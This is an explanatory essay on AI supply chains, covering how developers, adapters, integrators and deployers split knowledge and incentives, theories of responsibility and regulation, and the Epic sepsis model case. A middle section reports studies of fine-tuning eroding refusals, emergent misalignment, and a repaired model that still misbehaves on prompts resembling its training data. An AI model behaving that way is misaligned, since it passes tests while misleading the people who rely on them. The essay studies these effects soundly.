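# When many organisations build and use one AI system: conflicting goals, unequal knowledge and gaps in safety

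## Who makes, adapts, deploys and uses an AI system

Few organisations build an AI system from end to end. One company trains a model, another adapts it for a particular trade, a third builds it into a product and a fourth offers that product to the public. The organisations whose data, models, software and services go into one AI system form its AI supply chain. Firms divide the work this way because training a capable model takes data, computing power and expertise that most of them lack, and renting somebody else's model is cheap. But this also divides control over the finished system among firms with their own motives, each of which knows only its own part of the chain.

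That division can leave a safety gap, a hazard that no organisation in the chain has both the knowledge and the motive to remove. For example, a company may know about a fault but gain nothing by fixing it, while another that would fix it never learns of it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argued that even broad studies of algorithmic systems had mostly looked at one organisation at a time, although the behaviour that affects people often comes from several organisations' systems working together.

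### A chatbot from training data to customer

In an invented but ordinary example, an online shop for household appliances has a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, returns and repairs. A customer asks it how to reconnect a gas cooker.

The chain behind the answer begins with data suppliers: the websites and forums whose text the model learns from, the firms that assemble datasets, and the people, often working for outside vendors, who label examples. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) counts data providers among six roles in the chain and notes that they have a strong indirect influence on the output, whether or not they work with the model itself. Hobbyists who swap tips on gas fittings in a forum cannot know that a shop's chatbot will later repeat them.

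The developer trains the model, in this case a general-purpose one that can do many tasks and that other organisations build on. A cloud company, sometimes separate from the developer, runs the computers. Customers' software sends requests to the model over the internet, and the developer charges by use. Cobbe and colleagues describe a business with standard contracts, at least for smaller clients, and few if any checks on who the customers are or what they intend. The developer does have a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. It can also change or withdraw the model.

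An adapter then fine-tunes the model for its own purpose, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Here the examples are past conversations between shops and their customers, which give the model the tone and routines of shop service. An integrator turns the result into support software that it rents out. It writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), connects the model to order records and product manuals, and filters the replies. The appliance shop is the deployer, which puts the software to use and adds its own instructions, such as its returns policy. The customer is the user. The family in the flat upstairs, who would suffer from a gas leak, are affected third parties, people the system can harm who neither supplied nor chose it.

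Outside evaluators test models or products that they did not build. Regulators write and enforce the rules, which impose different legal duties on different parties. Hopkins and colleagues treat regulators as outsiders that may study the chain or intervene in it, and judged in 2025 that regulators had so far done little to shape it.

| Party | In the example | Gains and risks | Can see | Can change |
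|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Forum, dataset firm, labelling vendor | Fees or wages; misuse of its data | Its own data | What it supplies, and on what terms |
| Developer | AI company | Fees for use; scandal, lawsuits | Training data, test results, known weaknesses | The model, the usage policy, who has access |
| Adapter | Specialist in retail | Fees; blame for odd behaviour | Its own examples and tests | Its own version of the model |
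| Integrator | Seller of support software | Subscriptions; loss of clients | Its prompt, filters and connected records | Prompt, filters, choice of model |
| Deployer | Appliance shop | Lower staff costs; complaints, claims | Conversations, complaints, its customers' habits | Its own instructions; when a human takes over |
| User | Customer | A quick answer; bad advice | The replies | The question; whether to act on the answer |
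| Affected third party | Family upstairs | No gain; injury | Nothing | Nothing beforehand; may sue afterwards |
| Outside evaluator | Testing laboratory | Fees, reputation; loss of access | Whatever the tested firm opens up | Nothing directly; may publish |
| Regulator | Product-safety authority | Public trust; blame after an accident | What firms report or it can demand | Rules, fines, bans |

One company can hold several of these roles. A developer that runs its own public chatbot is also the integrator and deployer. This removes some of the boundaries between firms, but those between departments remain.

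Knowledge of an AI system and control over it are split among the organisations in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this split for regulated businesses such as banks. Developers know their models' limits and the ways they fail, but not how others will use them. The firms in the middle, which the paper calls "deployers", are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they tailor the model to the settings where harm occurs. The business at the end, which the paper calls the "user", knows best what it will use the system for and what a failure would cost, but may know nothing of weaknesses already found further up the chain. (The field has not settled on these terms.) The paper is a legal analysis that received funding from Microsoft, not a survey of what firms know. Its account does fit the appliance shop, whose staff knew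 that customers ask about gas but not how the model handles those questions.

The developer also has more bargaining power than the shop. The shop's support desk depends on the developer's model, while the developer has many other customers and would lose little if the shop left. Cobbe and colleagues point out that such a provider can change its terms or withdraw a service, and everyone who has built on it must then adjust.

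### Three ways a hazard stays uncovered

Suppose the chatbot gives the customer fluent instructions for the cooker but leaves out the leak test. There are three quite different explanations for why nobody prevented this, and each could be true on its own.

The parties may want different things. For example, the integrator might charge the shop for every conversation that ends without a human agent. Passing gas questions to a qualified person would then lose the integrator its fee and take up a shop employee's time, while the people in the building face most of the danger. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. The safety gap would remain even if everyone in the chain fully understood the danger.

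The organisations may also know different things, which is called information asymmetry. The developer knows from tests that the model writes confident repair instructions even when it has no manual to work from. The shop knows that half its cooker manuals were never added to the records. Each fact seems like a minor nuisance by itself. Someone who knew both would foresee the accident, but no one knows both.

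In the remaining case, the parties have the same goals and the same knowledge, but each assumes that another has done the safety work. For example, all of them agree that a chatbot should not coach people through gas repairs. The developer's usage policy tells customers to add safeguards against dangerous advice, so the developer relies on the integrator to add them. The integrator assumes that a well-known developer's model already refuses such questions, and the shop assumes that its supplier ran tests. As a result, the chatbot has no safeguard, even though nobody lied or cut corners.

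The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Conflicting goals call for liability rules or contract terms that change who pays for the damage. Unequal knowledge calls for disclosure. Misplaced reliance calls for making a named person responsible for the job and having someone else check it. A remedy for the wrong cause does little. For example, if the integrator earns more by keeping humans out of the conversation, sending it the developer's test results will not fix the problem.

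Real cases tend to mix the causes. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the business at the end of the chain may never learn of a risk. First, suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely to protect commercial secrets, so a conflict of goals causes the ignorance. Second, a supplier may have created a risk without noticing. Third, some risks come from interactions between several suppliers' technologies and appear only once the assembled system is in use.

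Remedies that rely on disclosure are poorly suited to that last possibility, because no one has the missing fact to disclose. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh illustrate it with a hypothetical chatbot that a company offers its staff for mental health support. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, and another model writes a reply to match. The remark about a bad day ends up as a formal report on a high-priority case, even though every component did roughly what its maker intended. Neumann and Singh argue that evaluators could easily miss this failure because most of them test either a model by itself or a finished product from the outside. Testing the model alone leaves out everything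 the other firms add, while testing the product may reveal the failure without showing which combination of parts produced it.

### What many parties can agree to avoid

One hope is that parties with conflicting goals can at least agree on what must not happen. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out a research agenda based partly on that hope. It covers how AI could contribute to human extinction and what technical research might do about it. The paper sorts 29 research directions by how many people or institutions delegate a task and how many AI systems carry it out. The simplest arrangement is one person instructing one system, and Critch and Krueger question whether studying it is enough. The harder arrangements involve many people and one system, or many people and many systems. One research direction for many people and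 one system is shareable execution control, which concerns ways for several parties to jointly control whether a system runs.

The paper focuses on extinction rather than catastrophe in general for two reasons, concreteness and agreeability. Talk of future global catastrophes from AI involves a great deal of speculation, and a technical discussion goes better when it focuses on a definite outcome that nearly everyone accepts as important, such as human survival. The paper compares extinction only with lesser catastrophes, but the same reasoning explains why people can agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to want. People with different religions, interests and politics rank possible futures differently. They would have to settle those differences to agree on what an AI system should bring about, but they can agree that it should not kill them all as long as they each rank that outcome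 last.

In an ordinary supply chain, this argument is strongest for harms that affect every party, and it weakens as fewer parties are affected. The developer, the shop and the family upstairs would all say that they want no gas leaks, but they would disagree about how many harmless questions the chatbot should refuse in order to prevent one, because refusals cost the shop money and the family would lose their home in a leak. Agreeing on the goal also doesn't settle who pays for prevention. Critch and Krueger quote Matheny, who called extinction risks market failures because an individual who invests in reducing them enjoys no perceptible benefit. If people have too little incentive to reduce a risk that threatens everyone, they must have even less to reduce one that falls on strangers.

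### How far along the chain a firm can see

Unequal knowledge comes partly from the structure of the supply chain. The shop has a contract with the integrator, the integrator with the adapter, and the adapter with the developer. The shop has no contract with the company that labelled the training data and has probably never heard of it. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a firm can see the accountability horizon. A firm more or less knows its direct contract partners, but often understands little about anyone even one or two steps further away. This makes it hard to assess risks and trace faults. If a face recognition service works badly on some groups of people, every application built on it inherits the defect. The firms downstream may not notice until their own product goes wrong, and even then they may be unable to tell where the fault began.

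For example, every organisation in the chain can add standing instructions, called system prompts, to the same model, and these can change its behaviour considerably. According to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, each organisation can see only its own instructions. The shop in the example may tell the chatbot to help as much as possible with repairs, unaware that the integrator has told it to avoid them.

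Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can inspect and run the model. Neumann and Singh grant that this helps evaluators, but the prompts, filters and connecting software around an open model can stay hidden. How far an organisation can see along the chain can also change. Cobbe and colleagues observe that a chain may take a different shape each time it runs, because the result from one service determines which service gets the data next. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents, systems that choose their own tools while they work, to make this worse, since an agent may pick a supplier that no human in the chain selected.

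*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) attempts to map the whole network from public documents. The researchers started with 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. For every month from November 2022 onwards, their software searched Google for each provider's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing", and collected the resulting news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model read each document twice and extracted every relationship it found between two organisations, recording who supplied, financed, owned, regulated or sued whom. By October 2026 this had yielded more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations and other actors. After the researchers removed actors that appeared fewer than three times and merged duplicates, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained.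 Of the 50 extracted relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right in every respect, one listed an established relationship as proposed, and four had sources they could not check.

Links in the map are concentrated in a small share of organisations. Google has the most (1,345 in the main ranking), ahead of Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Among companies alone, the best-connected tenth account for 80% of all links. Cen and colleagues work out how many equally connected companies would produce the same degree of concentration. The number is about 28 for links that involve AI models, in a network of 1,204 companies, and about 18 for chips and computing, in a network of 740. They conclude that concentration is rising, and two of their three measures over time support this. The third, the number of equally connected companies, has also risen, which on its own would suggest that concentration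 was falling. These figures are based on reported relationships, not money or volume of use, so they are a loose guide to who has power over whom.

The direction of the links is more informative about safety. Chip makers and computing firms sit furthest upstream, while government bodies, including the US military, and large corporate buyers sit furthest downstream, in chains they did not assemble. Some links pass through an intermediary. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The map shows which suppliers and customers are connected, but not what they have told each other. About 80% of the links rest on a single public document, private deals do not appear, and the search was run in English from a list of the biggest developers. The organisations closest to the user, such as the appliance shop or the small company that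 sells it software, would therefore scarcely appear.

### Many hands

After an accident, it can be hard to decide who is responsible. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody together, because both distort what responsibility means. Thompson instead asked whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person knew what they were doing and acted free of compulsion.

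*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses that people in large organisations use most. One is that somebody else would have done it anyway. If that excuse worked for one person, it would work for everyone, and no one would be responsible. So a developer cannot clear itself by pointing out that the shop would otherwise have rented a rival's model. Another excuse is ignorance, which excuses only people whose ignorance is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives who did not foresee a particular error are still responsible if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely. By this standard, a shop that sells gas cookers can hardly be excused for failing to expect questions about gas.

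Thompson concedes that even after each person has taken their share of blame, the shares may add up to much less than the damage. Thompson therefore also looks ahead, and proposes appointing particular people to oversee how an organisation works and change it where its structure makes disaster more likely. If they neglect the task, everyone knows whom to blame. These overseers have to be independent and know the organisation well, but Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because the best knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation.

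A single organisation has a board that can appoint an overseer, but a supply chain usually has no one in overall control, as Cobbe and colleagues stress. To extend the problem of many hands from people to firms, they draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in 1996 that computer systems raise the problem in a special form because groups make them and use components from elsewhere. Vendors then typically combined the components into one finished product. Now each supplier keeps running its own part as a service and can change it after the sale. Yet most proposed rules for algorithmic accountability assume that some entity has the power to control the system's inputs, structure or outputs, according to the legal site Jotwell's review of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues.

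Two studies from August 2026 examine responsibility between organisations, one through papers and interviews and the other through a large literature review. The first, *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers to identify 20 conditions under which nobody can effectively answer for what an AI system does. One of the better-supported conditions is the spread of responsibility across organisations, which appears in 24 passages in the papers and 24 in the interviews. The paper finds that at each boundary between firms, trade secrets, unequal information and missing documentation make the system harder to understand, and firms have a chance to pass the blame along. One engineer compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined an AI developer saying "I am just using someone else's component."

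Nguyen and colleagues go further than Thompson by claiming that some arrangements make accountability unachievable, however hard people try. Their evidence is weaker than this claim requires. The passage counts measure how well the material supports a theme, not how common the theme is in practice, and one researcher coded all the interviews, although the others reviewed the results. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes, so their position is closer to Thompson's call for redesign than their title suggests.

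*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Awareness of safety and fairness has grown, and companies have created specialised jobs for it, yet more than 120 of the studies report that such work loses out to other AI development. Contact with outsiders has also increased since about 2023. Companies consult experts such as doctors and ask users to test products, and some have begun to improve pay and conditions for the workers who label their data. However, companies mostly involve users after the main features are fixed, and through intermediaries such as user researchers. Unequal power, poor communication channels and weak incentives hinder all these contacts.

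The review relies mainly on interviews with company staff and left out studies that looked only at users, data labellers or public-sector developers, so it records one side of each relationship. It reports that designers struggle to explain a product to users when the product runs on a ready-made general-purpose model whose abilities the designers themselves do not understand. But the three kinds of outside contact that came up most often were with users, subject experts and data labellers, not between a developer and the firms that build on its model.

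## A firm adapts another firm's model

Few studies examine how developers deal with the firms that build on their models, but many have measured how the models change when adapted. After fine-tuning, a model often refuses fewer dangerous requests, even when the new training data contains nothing harmful.

### How harmless data can weaken safety training

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights. To fine-tune a model, a firm collects example prompts and pairs each with the reply it wants. Software then adjusts the weights in small steps to make those replies more probable. Many firms use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on instead. Both methods can also change behaviour that the examples don't cover.

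Refusing dangerous requests is one such behaviour. Before release, developers usually train a model on human judgements of its replies, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. A retail specialist's examples contain few refusals, because there is no reason to refuse a customer asking about a late parcel. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) suggested two ways such data could weaken this behaviour. The model may forget it, since neural networks tend to lose old skills while they train on new ones. Or the extra training in helpfulness may work against the training in harmlessness, because the two conflict when somebody asks for help with something dangerous.

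Other researchers have looked for the weakness in the safety training itself. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises their findings that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the weights, which makes it easy to undo. Models also tend to revert towards what they learned from their original training text, which is far larger than the set of safety examples. Some studies find more damage to safety when the adapting firm's data resembles the data that the developer used for safety training.

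Fine-tuning may weaken a model's refusals without removing its internal information about which requests are harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a simple classifier can still identify harmful requests from the model's internal activity after refusals have declined.

### How much safety gets lost

Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They trained both models on each of two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, Alpaca and Dolly. They gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies that scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3%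 to 16.1% for Llama 2. After training on Dolly, it rose slightly less, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2.

Adding 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals to the Alpaca training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the most harmful kind of reply about 20% of the time, roughly four times as often as before fine-tuning.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data, making 16 combinations of model and data. The average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests fell in 15 of the 16. Mathematics data changed the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. Computer code barely changed one model's rate but cut another's from 78% to 14%. So a firm adapting a model can't predict the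 effect on refusals from results for another model, or from how harmless its data looks. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers work for Lexsi Labs, which sells commercial licences for the repair software they describe.

In one case study, Seth and colleagues adapted a model to assess credit risk, using 1,035 loan decisions. Its decisions improved, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points, to 87.5%. But it refused none of the requests that invited it to lend unfairly, and 96% of its replies justified decisions with traits such as sex or religion. Seth and colleagues call this a collapse. That word is a little strong, since the original model had refused only 8% of those requests and used such justifications in 67% of its replies. A bank would have needed to test the model specifically on lending to notice either problem.

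The fine-tuned models that people publish seem to lose less safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited models from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share them. Eight variants of a small Llama model scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the version Meta had trained to follow instructions safely, though one scored 6 points higher. Variants of Qwen, a Chinese model, showed no average drop. The Llama average overstates accidental loss, because one of the eight is Meta's raw model from before the safety training and someone had deliberately removed the refusals from another. Without Meta's raw model, the average drop is about 3.1 points.

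Safety can also recover during training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on five harmless datasets, making five passes through each and testing the model after every pass. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. By the end, the smallest model was less safe on average than at the start, two were about the same and one had improved. Some loss of safety is therefore common but not certain, and a firm that doesn't test its adapted model can't know whether it became less safe.

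### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's answers to questions it has no reason to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes how Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect by training models on incorrect answers in many other narrow fields. They traced it to patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to badly behaved characters, and found that further training on a small amount of harmless data could reverse it.

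*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that affected models give harmful answers to harmless questions, while their answers to harmful questions hardly change. This differs from a loss of refusals, so a firm adapting the model would miss it if it only counted refusals.

The rate of misaligned answers can be high. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that its researchers had trained on medical, financial or sports data to show the effect. Between 27% and 35% of the models' answers to questions outside those subjects were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a much larger model on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 41%.

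Those researchers chose data that would cause the effect. An adapter might cause it by accident if its data contained a lot of wrong advice, for example if the retail specialist's old conversations included shop staff explaining gas fittings badly. It is unclear how likely this is. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training them on artificial pairs of instructions and replies with the same content did. This is only partly reassuring, because adapters usually train on pairs of prompts and replies, and software may have written some of them.

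Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but very uneven across questions. In one experiment in *An Emergent Mirage*, 40 good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model and protect it against further bad data. The researchers then noticed that the good examples were much longer than the others. Once they corrected for length, they could make the model misbehave again, and they suggest that both the misalignment and the fix may depend on surface features of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate depends on who or what judges the answers and on the judge's threshold for misalignment. It proposes counting a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the subject of the training and isn't just a sign that the model has become less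 capable.

### What each firm can see

In the appliance example, the developer knows which safety data it used, which refusals were hard to train and how the original model scored. It doesn't know what the retail specialist will train on, or that the adapted model will answer questions about gas. The specialist knows its own conversations and clients but has never seen the developer's safety data. If similarity between the two datasets does increase the damage, neither firm can assess that risk, because neither can see both datasets.

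How much the developer could see of the adaptation depends on how it supplies the model. If it publishes the weights, adapters train on their own computers and the developer sees nothing. If it fine-tunes the model for customers on its own servers, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it holds their data and could inspect it. Qi and colleagues point out that such inspection raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property. Inspection would also achieve little here, because an inspector looks for harmful examples and the data contains none.

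Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned firms are probably unaware that their fine-tuned model has become less safe. This is their judgement, not a survey result, but it fits what an adapter would see in its own tests. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87% to 57.5%, but a firm that tested only its medical knowledge would have missed this, because its score on medical exam questions barely changed (from 52.5% to 50.6%).

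Seth and colleagues argue that the adapter is usually best placed to measure and repair the loss, because the fault is in its version of the model. This is convincing for measurement, but repair can depend on the developer. The quickest methods calculate a correction from the model's weights before and after safety training and add it to the adapted model, so the adapter needs both sets of weights. In the clinical example, such methods took seconds but restored refusals to at most 72%. An overly strong correction cut refusals to 13.5% and wrecked the model's medical knowledge.

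Developers describe a model and its test results in a document called a model card, but this cannot supply all the information an adapter lacks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that safety results apply only to the exact version the developer tested, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model should run new evaluations. Not every adapter is required to do so, because an adapter takes on a developer's legal duties only above a certain threshold. Firms that use an adapted model know even less. Han and Takahashi describe organisations that load a fine-tuned model from a public site without knowing how its maker trained it, and must then decide whether to use it, patch it or leave it alone.

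### Why each firm does too little

Better information won't help much if safety work isn't profitable. In this illustration, which is the author's own and uses invented numbers, a developer and an adapter can both put effort into safety. Each unit of effort by either firm adds 10 to their joint earnings, which they split equally. An effort of x costs the firm that makes it x²/2, so each unit costs more than the last.

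If the developer's effort is d and the adapter's is a, the developer's profit is

5(d + a) − d²/2.

A little more effort brings the developer 5 per unit and costs it d per unit, so the developer gains by increasing d until it reaches 5. (In calculus terms, the derivative 5 − d is zero at d = 5.) The adapter's effort doesn't appear in this condition, so the developer chooses 5 whatever the adapter does. The adapter chooses 5 for the same reason.

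Now suppose that both firms had one owner, who would want to maximise

10(d + a) − d²/2 − a²/2.

A single owner of both firms receives the full gain of 10 from each extra unit of effort, so it raises both d and a to 10. When the firms are separate, each makes half the effort that would be best for the two together, because it pays the whole cost of its effort but receives half of the gain.

Each firm would earn 50 at the higher level instead of 37.5, but an agreement to work at that level would be hard to keep. If the adapter honours it and the developer quietly drops back to 5, the developer earns 62.5 and the adapter only 25. Splitting the revenue differently doesn't solve the problem either. A developer with 70% of the revenue would choose an effort of 7 and the adapter would choose 3, so total effort would still be 10. The single owner's choice is also best only for the firms. If each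 unit of effort also prevented 4 worth of harm to outsiders, such as the family upstairs, the best level for the firms and outsiders together would be 14 each.

### A bargain over revenue, and a rule that backfires

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) develops a fuller theory of this relationship. A developer and an adapter first bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then builds the model to some level of performance at its own expense. The adapter decides whether to take the model and how much to improve it, also at its own expense. Finally, they sell the product and divide the revenue as agreed. The firms know each other's costs, so the developer can work out how the adapter will respond to its choices.

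In this game, some adapters improve the model, some sell it unchanged and others stay out. Even a firm with all the bargaining power may choose to share revenue, because an adapter that received none would have no reason to improve the product. Under the cost formulas the paper analyses most closely, a developer that could dictate terms to an adapter whose costs are half its own would keep two-thirds of the revenue.

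Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator. Before the firms bargain, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapter or both. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split revenue equally, each earns 0.5 per unit of safety it adds, and its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added. Each firm therefore stops at 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5 without any rule.

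Suppose the regulator now requires the adapter to bring the product's safety up to 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the firms had already reached. The developer moves first and knows that the adapter has to comply. If the developer does nothing, the adapter must supply all 0.4. The adapter then earns 0.2 and spends 0.16, so it stays in business. The developer also receives 0.2 but spends nothing, which leaves it with more than the 0.1875 it made before. So the developer stops working on safety, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

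The table shows the results for a fixed, equal split. Laufer and colleagues work through the cases with no rule and with a rule for both firms. The two middle rows come from putting other numbers into their formulas.

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
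| Adapter must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With this split, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer still earns more by contributing. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum above 0.5 raises it, but the adapter does most of the safety work, and the developer adds just enough to keep the adapter from abandoning the deal. If the minimum is too high, the firms give up on the product.

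In practice the firms would bargain again after hearing about the rule. Laufer and colleagues calculate a case where a minimum of 0.49 applies to the adapter alone. The developer's share of revenue rises from half to about 88%, and safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49. The loss is tiny, but they also prove, for the simple version of their model, that any revenue split in which both firms get something has some minimum, below what the firms would do voluntarily, that makes the product less safe. They found the same pattern by computer in a version where the firms invest in performance as well as safety.

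A rule that binds both firms works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter must bring the product to 1, safety doubles to the level a single owner would choose, and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. They could not reach this level on their own, because each would gain by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues call the rule a commitment device because it lets each firm rely on the other's effort, and they suggest that this may be why some firms openly ask for regulation. In the same model, however, the developer also gains from a weak rule that binds only the adapter, so its support for regulation is better evidence of good intentions when the rule would bind the developer too.

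### How well the assumptions hold

In the model, safer products earn more. This is plausible for a hospital supplier that would lose clients after an accident, but less so where customers can't tell which products are safer or where accidents harm people who aren't customers. If safety brought in no revenue, the firms would do nothing voluntarily, so the developer would have no safety effort to cut back. A weak rule on the adapter could then only help, as long as the firms could afford to comply. The warning about weak rules therefore applies mainly where the developer already does more than the law would require.

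The theorem also assumes that the developer shares in the adapter's revenue. A developer that gives its weights away gets no share, so in the paper's model it has no reason to invest in safety in the first place. A developer with many customers does have a reason not to cut back. If a rule covers only medical products, for example, the developer still earns money from safety in all the other products that use its model. In one of the paper's examples, a developer supplies three adapters that all face the same minimum, and safety falls in two of the three products.

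The fine-tuning experiments contradict another assumption, that the adapter can only add to the developer's safety work. Suppose instead that fine-tuning destroys half of the developer's contribution (a variation on the paper's formulas, again with an equal split). The developer then gets half as much for its effort, so it contributes 0.125, of which about 0.06 survives. Without any rule, the product's safety reaches only 0.31. A weak rule can still backfire, but it lowers safety by at most about 0.03, compared with 0.125 in the original model. The product's lower safety before any rule is now the bigger problem.

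The least realistic assumption is that everyone can measure safety. The adapter has to know how much the developer has done to make the model safe before it can work out what is missing. The regulator has to know whether the product passes, and customers have to know what they are paying for. But safety tests of fine-tuned models disagree widely. Seth and colleagues found that the same medically trained model refused 80% of the harmful requests in one standard collection and 22% of those in another. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, some answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and an automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Even when replies made sense, judging them for harmful content led to different conclusions from judging them for compliance. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to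 the training set-up could alter the results.

A model can also pass a test and still be faulty. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment that researchers tried to repair with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight usual test questions, but it still misbehaved on two of them when the prompt resembled its earlier training data. A firm that received such a model to adapt wouldn't know which prompts to try.

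If nobody can measure the developer's contribution, the outcome can be worse than the backfiring in the model. A developer that did nothing would save the cost and keep its revenue, because neither the adapter nor the customers would notice. An adapter that trusted the developer's reputation would add its usual 0.25 and believe the product had reached 0.5, when the product would be at 0.25, below a legal minimum of 0.4. A rule for both firms therefore also has to specify which tests count. The credit model would have done well on a general test of refusals, so the tests need to cover what the product is for, and someone has to run them after the last firm has finished changing the model.

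## Hospitals buy a model that predicts sepsis

A hospital that buys a predictive model is usually the last organisation that can test it before it affects patients. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model after its release in 2018. In 2021, researchers at one of them reported that the model had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment has to start early, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. Hospitals also want a warning system because federal agencies judge them partly on their sepsis rates.

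Epic Systems makes electronic health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Epic trained the sepsis model and built it into that software, so the company is both developer and integrator. The hospital is the deployer, the doctors and nurses are the users, and the patients are affected third parties. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold, the software can alert the staff.

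The first version calculated the score by logistic regression, which multiplies each relevant fact in the patient's record by a weight and turns the total into a probability. Epic worked out the weights from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

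### The test at Michigan

Epic's information sheet for the model gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked this figure against their own hospital's records. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, they reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019.

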